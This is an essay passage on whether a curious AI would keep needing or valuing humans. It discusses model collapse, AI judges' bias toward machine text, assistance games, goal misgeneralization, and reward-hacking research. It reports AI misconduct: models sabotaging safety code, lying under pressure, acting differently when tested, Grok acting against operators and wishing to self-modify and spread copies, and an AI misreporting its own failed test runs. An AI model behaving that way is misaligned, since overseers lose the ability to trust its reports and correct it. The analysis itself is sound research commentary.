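An AI that had learned all it wanted to know about people might still keep them around if they were useful to it. People could supply data and ideas, judge which problems matter, or tell it what humans want. The fourth premise of the case for curious AI relies on such contributions.

Using a contribution, needing it and valuing it are different things. A hospital needs blood donors because nobody can yet make blood in a factory, and it would stop calling them if somebody could. A parent doesn't need the child's drawing on the fridge, but values it and wouldn't replace it with a better one from a shop. Today's AI systems use what people supply. People could rely on this for their safety only if a much more capable AI still needed their contributions, or valued them the way the parent values the drawing.

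### Training on machine-made data

Language models learn from text that people wrote. To find out what happens without it, researchers train a model on human data, have it generate new data, train the next model on that, and repeat. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the two best-known results. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues found that quality or variety fell from round to round unless the training data included enough fresh real data. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues found that rare material disappeared and that the models drifted towards a degenerate version of what they had first learned, a decline that researchers call model collapse.

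Rare material can disappear by chance alone when models train on other models' output. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain beetle, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 texts to train its successor. The probability that none of them mentions the beetle is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the successor learns nothing about the beetle, and neither does any model after it. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that real models lose rare material faster than this because they tend to leave it out of what they generate. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls the end point "total collapse", where a model retains no information about the original data.

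The process is much slower with more data. If the model writes 10,000 texts, the chance of losing the beetle in one round falls to about 1 in 22,000. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out the rate for some simple distributions and concluded that forgetting takes a long time when there are many samples.

Developers can also avoid collapse by keeping the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models got steadily worse when each round's generated data replaced the earlier data, but did not collapse when it accumulated alongside the original human data. The second result held for models of different sizes and designs.

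A simpler case shows why. Suppose you measure the heights of 100 people, and heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. Your estimate of the average will typically be off by 0.7 centimetres. A computer then invents 100 heights around your estimate, someone estimates the average from those alone, and so on. Each round adds a new random error of the same size, so after 100 rounds the typical error is

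0.7 × √100 = 7 centimetres

If everyone instead keeps all the earlier heights, the new batch in round k is only one part in k of the total, and its error counts for correspondingly less. The typical error after 100 rounds is then

0.7 × √(1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/100²) ≈ 0.9 centimetres

By that point 99 percent of the heights are invented, but the 100 real ones still hold the estimate in place.

These results support the claim that an AI training on its own output needs another source of information. They don't show that AI will always depend on people, as some people conclude. An archive can supply what humans have already written, even if the writers are dead, and instruments can supply fresh data about galaxies or proteins. Only living people can supply fresh data about living people, but an AI would want that data only if it had some other reason to care what they do.

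### Learning without human examples

Some systems have learned a great deal with no human examples. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, played against itself, and became stronger than the best earlier programs. It trained entirely on games it had generated, but it didn't collapse, because the rules determined who won each game and the program could not make up the results.

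In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did something similar with a language model. The model writes small programming problems as the proposer, then tries to solve them as the solver. The solver has to find a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. Python runs the code and checks the answers, so nobody has to write the problems or the answers.

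The solver earns a point for a correct answer. The proposer earns more for problems that are hard but possible. If the solver gets a problem right in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75, one it gets right in seven gets 0.125, and one it always or never solves gets zero. This closely resembles the learning-progress rewards that researchers use for curiosity, since it steers the model towards what it is close to being able to do.

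The best version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised its average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 percent, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. It gained 15.2 points in mathematics, though it had practised only on code. Another base model, Llama 3.1, had a smaller gain, from 16.0 to 19.2 percent, and a rival method that used human-selected problems reached 20.5.

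The name *Absolute Zero* is an overstatement, because Zhao and colleagues started from models already trained on an enormous amount of human text and code. Their method improved abilities those models already had, without needing people to keep setting problems. They want to remove that need partly because they expect human problems to have little left to teach a superintelligent system. If they are right, people's ideas would be least useful to the kind of AI that could threaten people.

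While working, the Llama version also wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and ask for research on safer training. The remark is weak evidence about the model's goals, because the reward encouraged the proposer to set problems that would usually defeat a solver, and talk of outsmarting may only be a grandiose description of that job. But developers who stop using human examples may lose a source of decent behaviour as well as skill. Models get much of their knowledge of how to behave decently from human writing, and Python checks only whether the code gives the right answer.

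### How models rate human work

A Python script can't check whether a law is fair or whether a research question is worth spending ten years on. If people are better than machines at judging such things, a curious AI has a reason to consult them, provided that it can recognise good human judgement, which current models have trouble doing.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, borrowed a method from studies of job discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. They took 109 products from a shopping site and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write a second advertisement for each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several other models then saw the human and the machine-written advertisement for the same product and had to recommend one to a client. A second experiment did this with the abstracts of 100 scientific papers. Human research assistants also made the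 choices without knowing who had written what. The shares that chose GPT-4's version were:

| Who chose | Product advertisements | Paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| Llama-3-70b | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 53% | 52% |
| Human assistants | 28% | 60% |

People also liked GPT-4's abstracts, so the models may have been right that these were better. That explanation fits the advertisements less well, because the products were the same and most people chose the human version. However, Laurito and colleagues had few human judges and call that comparison preliminary.

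In the published version of the study, which added film summaries and more models, every model chose machine-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the study's data to test whether each model favoured its own writing. After allowing for how good each writer was and how much each judge liked machine text in general, the bonus for a model's own text was 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. A bonus of 3.4 points or more would probably have shown up in the data. So these models seem to prefer machine prose in general, and a person who loses out with one AI judge can't expect fairer treatment from another company's.

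*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found the same preference in summaries. Models favoured machine-written summaries over human ones, even when a smaller model had written the machine summary, and the preference was stronger when the wording of the two differed more.

Other tests do find models favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and even models whose answers were among the worst showed this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater ability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it.

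None of this shows that models look down on people. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), three models gave the same text higher scores when it was labelled with a human name than with the name of an AI. The bias against human work seems to come from how the text reads, so a person can easily get around it by, for example, having an AI rewrite an advertisement. But Laurito and colleagues point out that this would work like a tax on anyone who wants to take part in the market.

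At the research organisation Epoch AI, machine-written work was not better than human work, which makes a preference for its smooth prose matter more. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

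*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, a pilot in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A human colleague could have caught the mistake, but that would have helped only if the AI had been willing to believe the colleague over its own report.

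### Whether people still judge better

People are still better than AI at some kinds of judgement. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score proposals for AI safety research from 1 to 5. They then selected 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and tended to agree on which was better. The paper estimates that human researchers agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But agreement with researchers is only a proxy for being right, and a model with better judgement than theirs would score lower for disagreeing with their mistakes.

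Humans have already lost their edge in designing experiments on AI itself. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured how much computing their experiments used to reach a given result. A separate AI wrote all the code for the models' experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, and the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Because the problems were fixed, the study did not test skill at choosing which questions to investigate.

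In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics and paired the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist. Graders compared them without knowing which was Snyder's. GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's 9 percent of the time, but most of the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten him more often than not. The models mostly did worse when the graders judged how much a study would teach us about something important.

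This seems to offer only weak support for Musk's remark that the hard part of understanding the universe is knowing what to ask, because the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. There may be no stable quality for a machine to learn. Hall and Myers wonder whether a good question in their field is partly a "relational good", something people value because a human made it.

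For now, scientists and AI systems divide the work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers a study of over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked for broad directions to explore, but they usually supplied specific research questions themselves and had the AI refine or assess them. They came back to clarify, check or revise the AI's output after about a third of their requests.

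Using AI to generate ideas faster creates more work at later stages of research. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) reports that nearly half also had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The bottleneck has moved to physical experiments and checking results, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls how to validate AI-generated ideas the biggest question in this area for policymakers and funders.

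An AI that wanted to understand the universe today would depend heavily on people to run laboratories, repair telescopes and notice when a result was nonsense. But anything that could do this work would meet the need, and people do it now because robots and automatic checks aren't yet good enough. The need for people could shrink quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on paid freelance projects matches or beats a professional's, and its best score was 2.5 percent when it started. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Fable 5. Professionals still did better on more than four projects in five, but a plan for living safely with superintelligence can't depend on them keeping that lead.

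### Asking people what they want

People know something about what they want, and they are likely to keep this advantage for longer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a proposal for safe AI on it. They describe a person and a machine as players in an "assistance game". Both receive the same payoff, which measures how good the outcome is for the person. Only the person knows their own preferences, so the machine has to infer them from what the person says and does.

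Suppose the machine could sell a house on its owner's behalf. The sale would be worth either +10 or −12 to the owner, and the machine thinks each equally likely. Its options are worth

Sell without asking: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−12) = −1

Do nothing: 0

Ask, and sell only if the owner agrees: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The machine gains 5 points by asking because the owner stops the sale when it would do harm. It has the same reason to let the owner switch it off, because someone reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine is about to do something they don't want.

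The gain depends on the machine's uncertainty. If p is the probability that the owner wants to sell, then selling without asking is worth 10p − 12(1 − p), and asking is worth 10p. The last column of the table compares asking with the better of the other two options:

| Chance that the owner wants to sell | Sell without asking | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 5 | 5 |
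| 70% | 3.4 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Once the machine is certain, it gains nothing by asking, even if it is wrong. A machine that is confidently mistaken about what people want will therefore ignore them just when they most need to stop it. In practice, it would stop asking before it was certain. If we subtract 1 point for the time and annoyance a question causes the owner, the machine should sell without asking once p is above about 92 percent.

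People also make mistakes about their own interests. Suppose a fraction q of the owner's answers are wrong, either agreeing to a bad sale or refusing a good one. When p is 90 percent, asking is worth 9 − 10.2q, compared with 7.8 for selling at once. So if the owner is wrong more than about 12 percent of the time, the machine should sell without asking. As machines get better at predicting what people want, human answers have to be more reliable to be worth having.

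The best reply is that an AI would always be uncertain about what people want. People's wishes change, they often find out what they want only when they face a choice, and a powerful AI would keep creating choices nobody has faced before. This reply has some merit, but an AI can also reduce its uncertainty without asking. It might predict its owner's answer from old letters and bank statements, or from data on millions of other owners, and if the prediction were good enough, it would not need to ask.

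A more serious problem for the case for curious AI is that the machine in an assistance game cares about the owner's payoff from the start. Suppose instead that the sale is worth 10 to the machine whatever the owner wants. Selling at once then brings it 10, while asking first brings it only 5 on average, because the owner will refuse half the time. A curious AI planning an experiment on people is in much the same position. It might well ask them what they want, since the answer is information, and then do the experiment anyway. Assistance games explain why an AI would need people's judgement by assuming that it already cares about them, so they don't show that an AI would come to care about people because it needed their judgement.

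### Trade with a superior worker

The principle of comparative advantage seems to leave a place for human work even if AI surpasses people at everything. In 1817, the economist David Ricardo explained how England and Portugal could both gain by trading cloth for wine, even if Portugal made both goods with less labour. They gain when each country specialises in the good it can make by giving up less of the other good than its partner would.

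Suppose that in an hour an AI can either draw up 1,000 designs or make 100 inspections, and that a person can manage one design or one inspection. The AI is far better at both, but in the time it takes to make one inspection it could draw up 10 designs, while the person could draw up only one. If the AI gives the person five designs per inspection, it comes out five designs ahead, and the person gets five designs for an hour's work instead of one. On this argument, people would still be useful to an AI even if, as Musk predicts, machines beat them at every task.

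The mathematics is correct, but it guarantees only that some trade would benefit both sides, not that the person will earn enough to live on.

The AI in the example hires a person because its own time is scarce, but an AI can make copies of itself. Suppose a copy runs on one kilowatt. It makes 100 inspections an hour, so each one takes 0.01 kilowatt-hours, and the AI has no reason to pay a person more than that. Someone who makes eight inspections a day would earn at most 0.08 kilowatt-hours. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, so the wage would cover a thirtieth of that, with nothing left for the energy lost in growing food, let alone for a home. (The AI's figures are invented. Slower machines, or a person with a rare skill, would give a better result.)

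Something like this happened to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull carts, and presumably they were always worth hiring at some price, but for most of them that price was below the cost of their feed. Yudkowsky used horses to make the same point in his 2024 reply about Arnault's fortune.

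Ricardo's argument also assumes that traders don't rob each other. In his model, Portugal could trade with England but couldn't take it over and put more productive workers there. A superintelligence could do the equivalent to people. If the land and energy that keep one person alive could run machines that do the work of a thousand, an AI that cared only about output would do better to take those resources than to trade. People who owned land or shares could live on the income without working, but only if the AI respected their property. An AI that wanted as much output as possible from every planet would not leave Earth its sunlight, but one with some regard for people might, because it would give up very little by doing so.

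Musk's idea of people as the last line of safety for digital intelligence is more plausible, because a backup can be valuable without doing any work. Suppose an AI that uses all the Sun's light thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a fault will disable all its machines and that only people could restart them. Keeping people around is then worth, on average, a millionth of everything it has, which is about 2,200 times Earth's share of the sunlight. This need could be real, and it wouldn't fade as the AI got better at everyday tasks.

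But the AI would need people for this only if they were the best backup available. It could instead build simple, hardy machines of several unrelated designs, store them in different places, and give them instructions for restarting the rest. Those machines wouldn't need an atmosphere, and they would be less likely than people to use the breakdown to stay in charge. Even if people turned out to be more robust, the AI might need only a few thousand with the right training.

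### Work that no machine could replace

An AI could also want human contributions because humans made them, as a parent wants a child's drawing. Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, but people still watch human players and hardly ever watch the stronger programs play each other. Audiences never watched only for the best moves, so human games kept their value after programs became stronger.

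Curiosity gives an agent no reason to care whether information came from a person, a telescope or a copy of itself, except as a clue to how reliable it is. In OMNI, a language model picked tasks that people would find interesting. It could apply this human standard without consulting anyone because it had learned the standard from human writing. Current models rate a text higher when it is attributed to a human, possibly because they absorbed from human writing the value people place on each other's work. But when they choose directly between a human's text and a machine's, most of them still pick the machine's.

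## Whether training produces the curiosity that developers intend

The arguments so far depend on an AI having the curiosity its developers describe. But developers can only reward behaviour, and a system with a different goal might have earned the same rewards.

### Many aims fit the same training

Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that its trainers reward whenever it acts curious. After many rounds of training, it uncovers Mayan cities in the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's icy moons, and passes every test of curiosity. It might have learned to want what its trainers hoped it would, or it might have the aim described earlier, which a powerful AI could satisfy by emptying the solar system so that nothing was left to find out. A version of that aim that gave more weight to facts humans find interesting would also have led the AI to Guatemala and Neptune.

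The AI might also be curious only about things that already exist. In training, it would behave the same as an AI that was also curious about things that could exist, because neither could explore a city that doesn't exist yet. But it might forbid people to have children, because it would have no interest in what those children would do and each birth would complicate the things it did want to know about. In another of Alexander's examples, the AI finds that the most unpredictable thing about people is how their fingerprints form, and that their food is uninteresting. It grows a trillion human fingers in vats and restricts people to eating nutrient sludge.

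More training of the same kind doesn't help. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the AI has one aim rather than another are

odds after training = odds before × P(record | aim 1) / P(record | aim 2)

If both aims lead to the rewarded action in every one of a million training episodes, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. (Neural networks don't literally apply this rule, so the "odds before" stand for how easily a network picks up each aim.) Only a situation where the two aims lead to different actions can distinguish them.

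Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in the platform game CoinRun, and in training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still dodged obstacles as well as before, so it had kept its skills but was using them for a different goal. In a second game, they rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every one helped the agent open more chests. In mazes with many keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

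Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels reduced the failures. Developers of a curious AI could likewise look for cases where the aims conflict and add them to the training. But the aims in Alexander's examples conflict only when the AI is able to empty a solar system or stop people from having children, and no one can safely test it by giving it that power. A simulation might work if the AI couldn't tell it was in one.

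Alexander also speculates that near misses are unusually bad with curiosity, since an AI whose curiosity about people is slightly wrong might want to dissect them. The right kind is hard to specify because human curiosity is selective. Many people would rather hear about a neighbour's divorce than about the chemistry of cement. To give an AI this curiosity, developers would have to teach it which facts matter to people, and that depends largely on what people value.

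### What language models learn from rewards

Language models can also learn more than their trainers meant to reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated situations. In 12 percent of attempts at one task, it sabotaged code intended for safety research. When the researchers instead told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated almost all the time but misbehaved 75 to 90 percent less in other situations.

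Both versions rewarded cheating, but what the model learned apparently depended on whether the cheating broke a rule. Developers of a curious AI might therefore be able to influence what it learns by explaining why they reward exploration. However, the rewarded behaviour alone isn't enough to predict what it will learn.

Punishing bad behaviour is just as ambiguous. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) explains that during training a second model rates how serious any undesirable behaviour is, and the program cuts the reward accordingly. A model can avoid the penalty by not deceiving anyone, or by deceiving people in ways that the second model doesn't detect. Safety tests have a similar weakness, since a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 said 9 percent of the time that it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledges that it could also have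 noticed without saying so.

Musk hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings will catch such problems. Zvi Mowshowitz worries that Musk would train models on what those tools show, which safety researchers call the most forbidden technique. If developers penalise every deceptive thought a tool detects, the model may learn to think deceptively in ways the tool can't detect, and the developers would then lose their best way of checking.

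### Grok's instructions and the events of July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok is the best-known product built under the slogan of truth-seeking. Part of its behaviour comes from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. In 2025, the prompt for Grok on the social network X told it to be "extremely skeptical", not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and to stick to truth-seeking and neutrality, as *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports.

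xAI made the prompt public after an incident in May 2025, in which Grok engaged in Holocaust denial and kept bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes the worse episode that followed in July. xAI had just told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Within days, Grok was calling itself MechaHitler, repeating stereotypes about Jews, and naming Adolf Hitler as the right person to deal with them.

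Grok defended these posts as uncomfortable truths, but some were false. It wrote that a woman in a video screenshot was celebrating the deaths of white children in recent Texas floods, and it tagged an X account that seems to have had nothing to do with her. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods.

xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness, but its own explanation blamed other lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that, according to the company, an update on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions to find which ones caused the behaviour. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to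 reply like a human and keep things engaging. In threads full of hate speech, Grok therefore produced more of it. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the line about offending people didn't appear anywhere in the prompts that xAI had published until then, so outsiders could not have spotted the problem by reading them.

The same week, xAI released Grok 4. When a user asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes inferred that it ought to agree with its maker and searched X for Musk's opinions. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the MechaHitler meme and gave that as the answer. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

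Yudkowsky and Soares take these events as evidence for their view that nobody knows how to build exact desires into an AI. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that training an AI to seek truth does not make it robustly care about truth. They also doubt Musk's later plan to retrain Grok on cleaned-up data, because the training would still not determine what the model wants.

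The July events are weaker evidence about curiosity than they may appear, because a system prompt is a set of instructions rather than a drive, and deleting one sentence from it can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight. By xAI's account, Grok was following instructions to be engaging and match the tone of the thread. This shows that instructions about style can override instructions about truth, and that a company can call its product truth-seeking while the product spreads falsehoods. It doesn't show what would happen if someone trained a model from the start to be curious.

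Nothing xAI has published suggests that it has tried to train its models to be curious. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on office work, programming, web development and computer-aided design. The card's section on behaviour includes tests for dishonesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but none for curiosity. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) states the company's mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". To prevent a loss of human control, xAI relies on oversight, training against deception and sycophancy, and tests in closed environments, much as other companies do. None of these measures depends on the idea that curiosity itself would keep people safe.

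### Grok's honesty in tests

xAI has measured honesty, at least, with a test called MASK. The testers first ask the model a question in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then find out separately what it believes. They count a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer contradicts them. In a separate sycophancy test, a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. The table combines xAI's figures with one for a programming model that *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* took from the company's model card.

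| Model | Lied under pressure | Gave in to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | not given |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | 49% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly | 46% | 23% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 4% |

xAI's safety framework at the time set a limit of 50 percent for lying, and Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it a week after the framework came out. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model mainly for programming.

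xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that training the model to be honest makes it lie less, yet Grok 4.1 lied slightly more than Grok 4. Both can be true if Grok 4.1 would have lied even more without the training. Grok 4.20 did much better, and xAI suggests that this may be because it follows instructions better. If so, its honesty comes partly from obedience, and someone who instructs it to lie might get a different result.

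The newest lying rates are far lower, at 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5 and 1.9 percent for Grok 4.6. But they can't be compared with the earlier rates, because xAI had stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role.

In xAI's own audit, Grok 4.1 validated users' delusions 8 percent of the time and Grok 4.20 did so 2 percent of the time. Grok 4.1 did worse in outside testing. The Guardian (2026) reported that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found it "extremely validating" of delusional users and that it often added new material to their delusions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did much better. A model that cared about truth above all would presumably not add to a false belief to please someone.

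### Safety work at xAI

xAI's record on safety work also matters for the fifth premise, because someone has to check whether training produced the intended drive. The company released Grok 4 without the safety report that is standard in the industry, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and published a model card only later. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*.

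Around the same time, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as a form of censorship, as The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* also reports. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that Tesla and SpaceX make very safe products without a safety team. Mowshowitz pointed out that both companies have people who work specifically on safety.

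xAI has also advertised for engineers to build safeguards for Grok's image, video and audio tools, in xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*. But its problems have continued. In June, Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported on a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported in October that a former xAI engineer had described Grok's risks to the New York City Council.

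In November, Oregon and Virginia sued xAI's parent company SpaceX and its affiliates, alleging that Grok had generated sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. The company said that such material "has no place on X or in Grok", that users had deliberately bypassed its safeguards, and that it had since tightened them (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). New Mexico filed a similar suit on 1 December (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*).

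The staffing matters more than the lawsuits because Musk's plan requires unusually careful work to find out what a model has learned to want, and these accounts suggest that few people at xAI had that job for much of this period. The lawsuits concern image tools and the people who misused them, so they aren't evidence of whether a curious AI would value humans.

### What models do without a task

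One way to look for a drive in a model is to see what it does without instructions. xAI asked Grok 4.20 what it would choose if it had no duties or constraints, and reports that the model expressed desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, spread copies of itself, and explore the universe.

The last of these fits Musk's plan. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts the other three for almost any ambitious agent, and none of the four involves people. But the answer is weak evidence of what Grok wants. Science fiction in a model's training data includes many stories in which a machine without constraints says just this, and Grok's training data probably also includes text about xAI's mission. xAI doesn't give the wording of the question or say how often Grok answered this way.

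What a model does is better evidence of its curiosity than what it says when asked. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six leading models a memory and a loop that kept them running, but no task. In 18 runs, the models either worked on projects over many rounds, studied their own thinking, or developed theories about their own nature. Some models did the same thing in every run. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely in 2025, the copies nearly always turned to questions about consciousness. These models found something to do, but what they did depended heavily on the model, and much of it was about themselves rather than the universe.

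Other tests give the model a task that rewards exploration. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), Pan, Xie and Wilson had models play Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine things such as water and earth to discover new ones. Most models found fewer things than people did, though OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, found more. People also chose combinations that were likely to open up further ones, while most models mainly tried whatever they had tried least. Today's models would probably do much better, but this would show only that they can explore well when a game calls for it, not that they want to.

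Researchers could run a stricter test, modeled on the experiment in which monkeys gave up some of their water to learn what was coming. They could let a model earn points on a task and trade a few of them for answers to questions that have no bearing on the task. If the model kept trading in many different settings, including ones that don't resemble a test of curiosity, it would be behaving as if it had terminal curiosity. Its choice of questions would also show whether it was more interested in people than in, say, prime numbers.

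### Curiosity as one trait among several

Other companies don't rely on curiosity to make their models safe. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will be curious, but also calm, warm, direct, open and courageous. It asks Claude to follow the evidence wherever it leads, and separately to care about the people it talks to and anyone else its actions affect.

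The constitution also tells Claude to prioritize human oversight over its other values for now. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage or escape to prevent people from correcting it or shutting it down. Anthropic includes this rule because training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values without knowing it. The rule therefore allows for the possibility that the fifth premise is false.

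In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Curiosity is not among them. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within boundaries OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

Under both documents, care for people doesn't have to depend on finding them interesting, so a model that loses interest in someone still has a reason to treat them well. But writing down several values doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. A model that has only learned to sound warm and curious could have much the same training record as one that is warm and curious.

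An AI's care for people can also conflict with human oversight. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 sometimes acted against the people running it when it found evidence that they were doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village. It did so in 14 percent of the relevant scenarios, down from 22 percent for Grok 4.1. xAI counts this as sabotage and treats the decrease as an improvement. That is reasonable if the AI might be mistaken about the evidence, but the villagers would be worse off if it were right.

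### Whose values

Musk objects that companies use such lists of values to impose their own morality, and he has a point, because a small number of people at each company decide what goes into documents that affect users all over the world. Alexander also finds this disturbing, and says that even people who like the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 should worry about making them permanent, because that could end moral progress. People once accepted slavery and changed their minds partly because they noticed that it contradicted their other beliefs. An AI that had learned the morality of that time too well might have prevented that change.

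Although xAI aims for truth-seeking, someone there still has to decide which sources its AI should trust and what counts as bias, and that person has often been Musk. When Grok said that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, which NPR notes was true, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions evidently reflected his role in these decisions.

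Alexander would eventually like an AI to reason about morality for itself. It might start from the idea of morality in human literature and work out what people would think if they were wiser and more honest with themselves. He doesn't think anyone should try this yet, because developers would get it wrong.

Musk's other objection was the Waluigi effect, the idea that a model trained to be good can easily flip to the opposite. In 2023, Alexander saw little evidence for it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Nazis, and it refused to praise Hitler even after Alexander had repeatedly got it to praise other historical figures.

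Later evidence is more favorable to Musk. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of ordinary questions, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. But if a model's behavior can reverse like this, curiosity offers no protection. As Alexander points out, a curious AI might come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

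### Rewarding an AI for widening people's options

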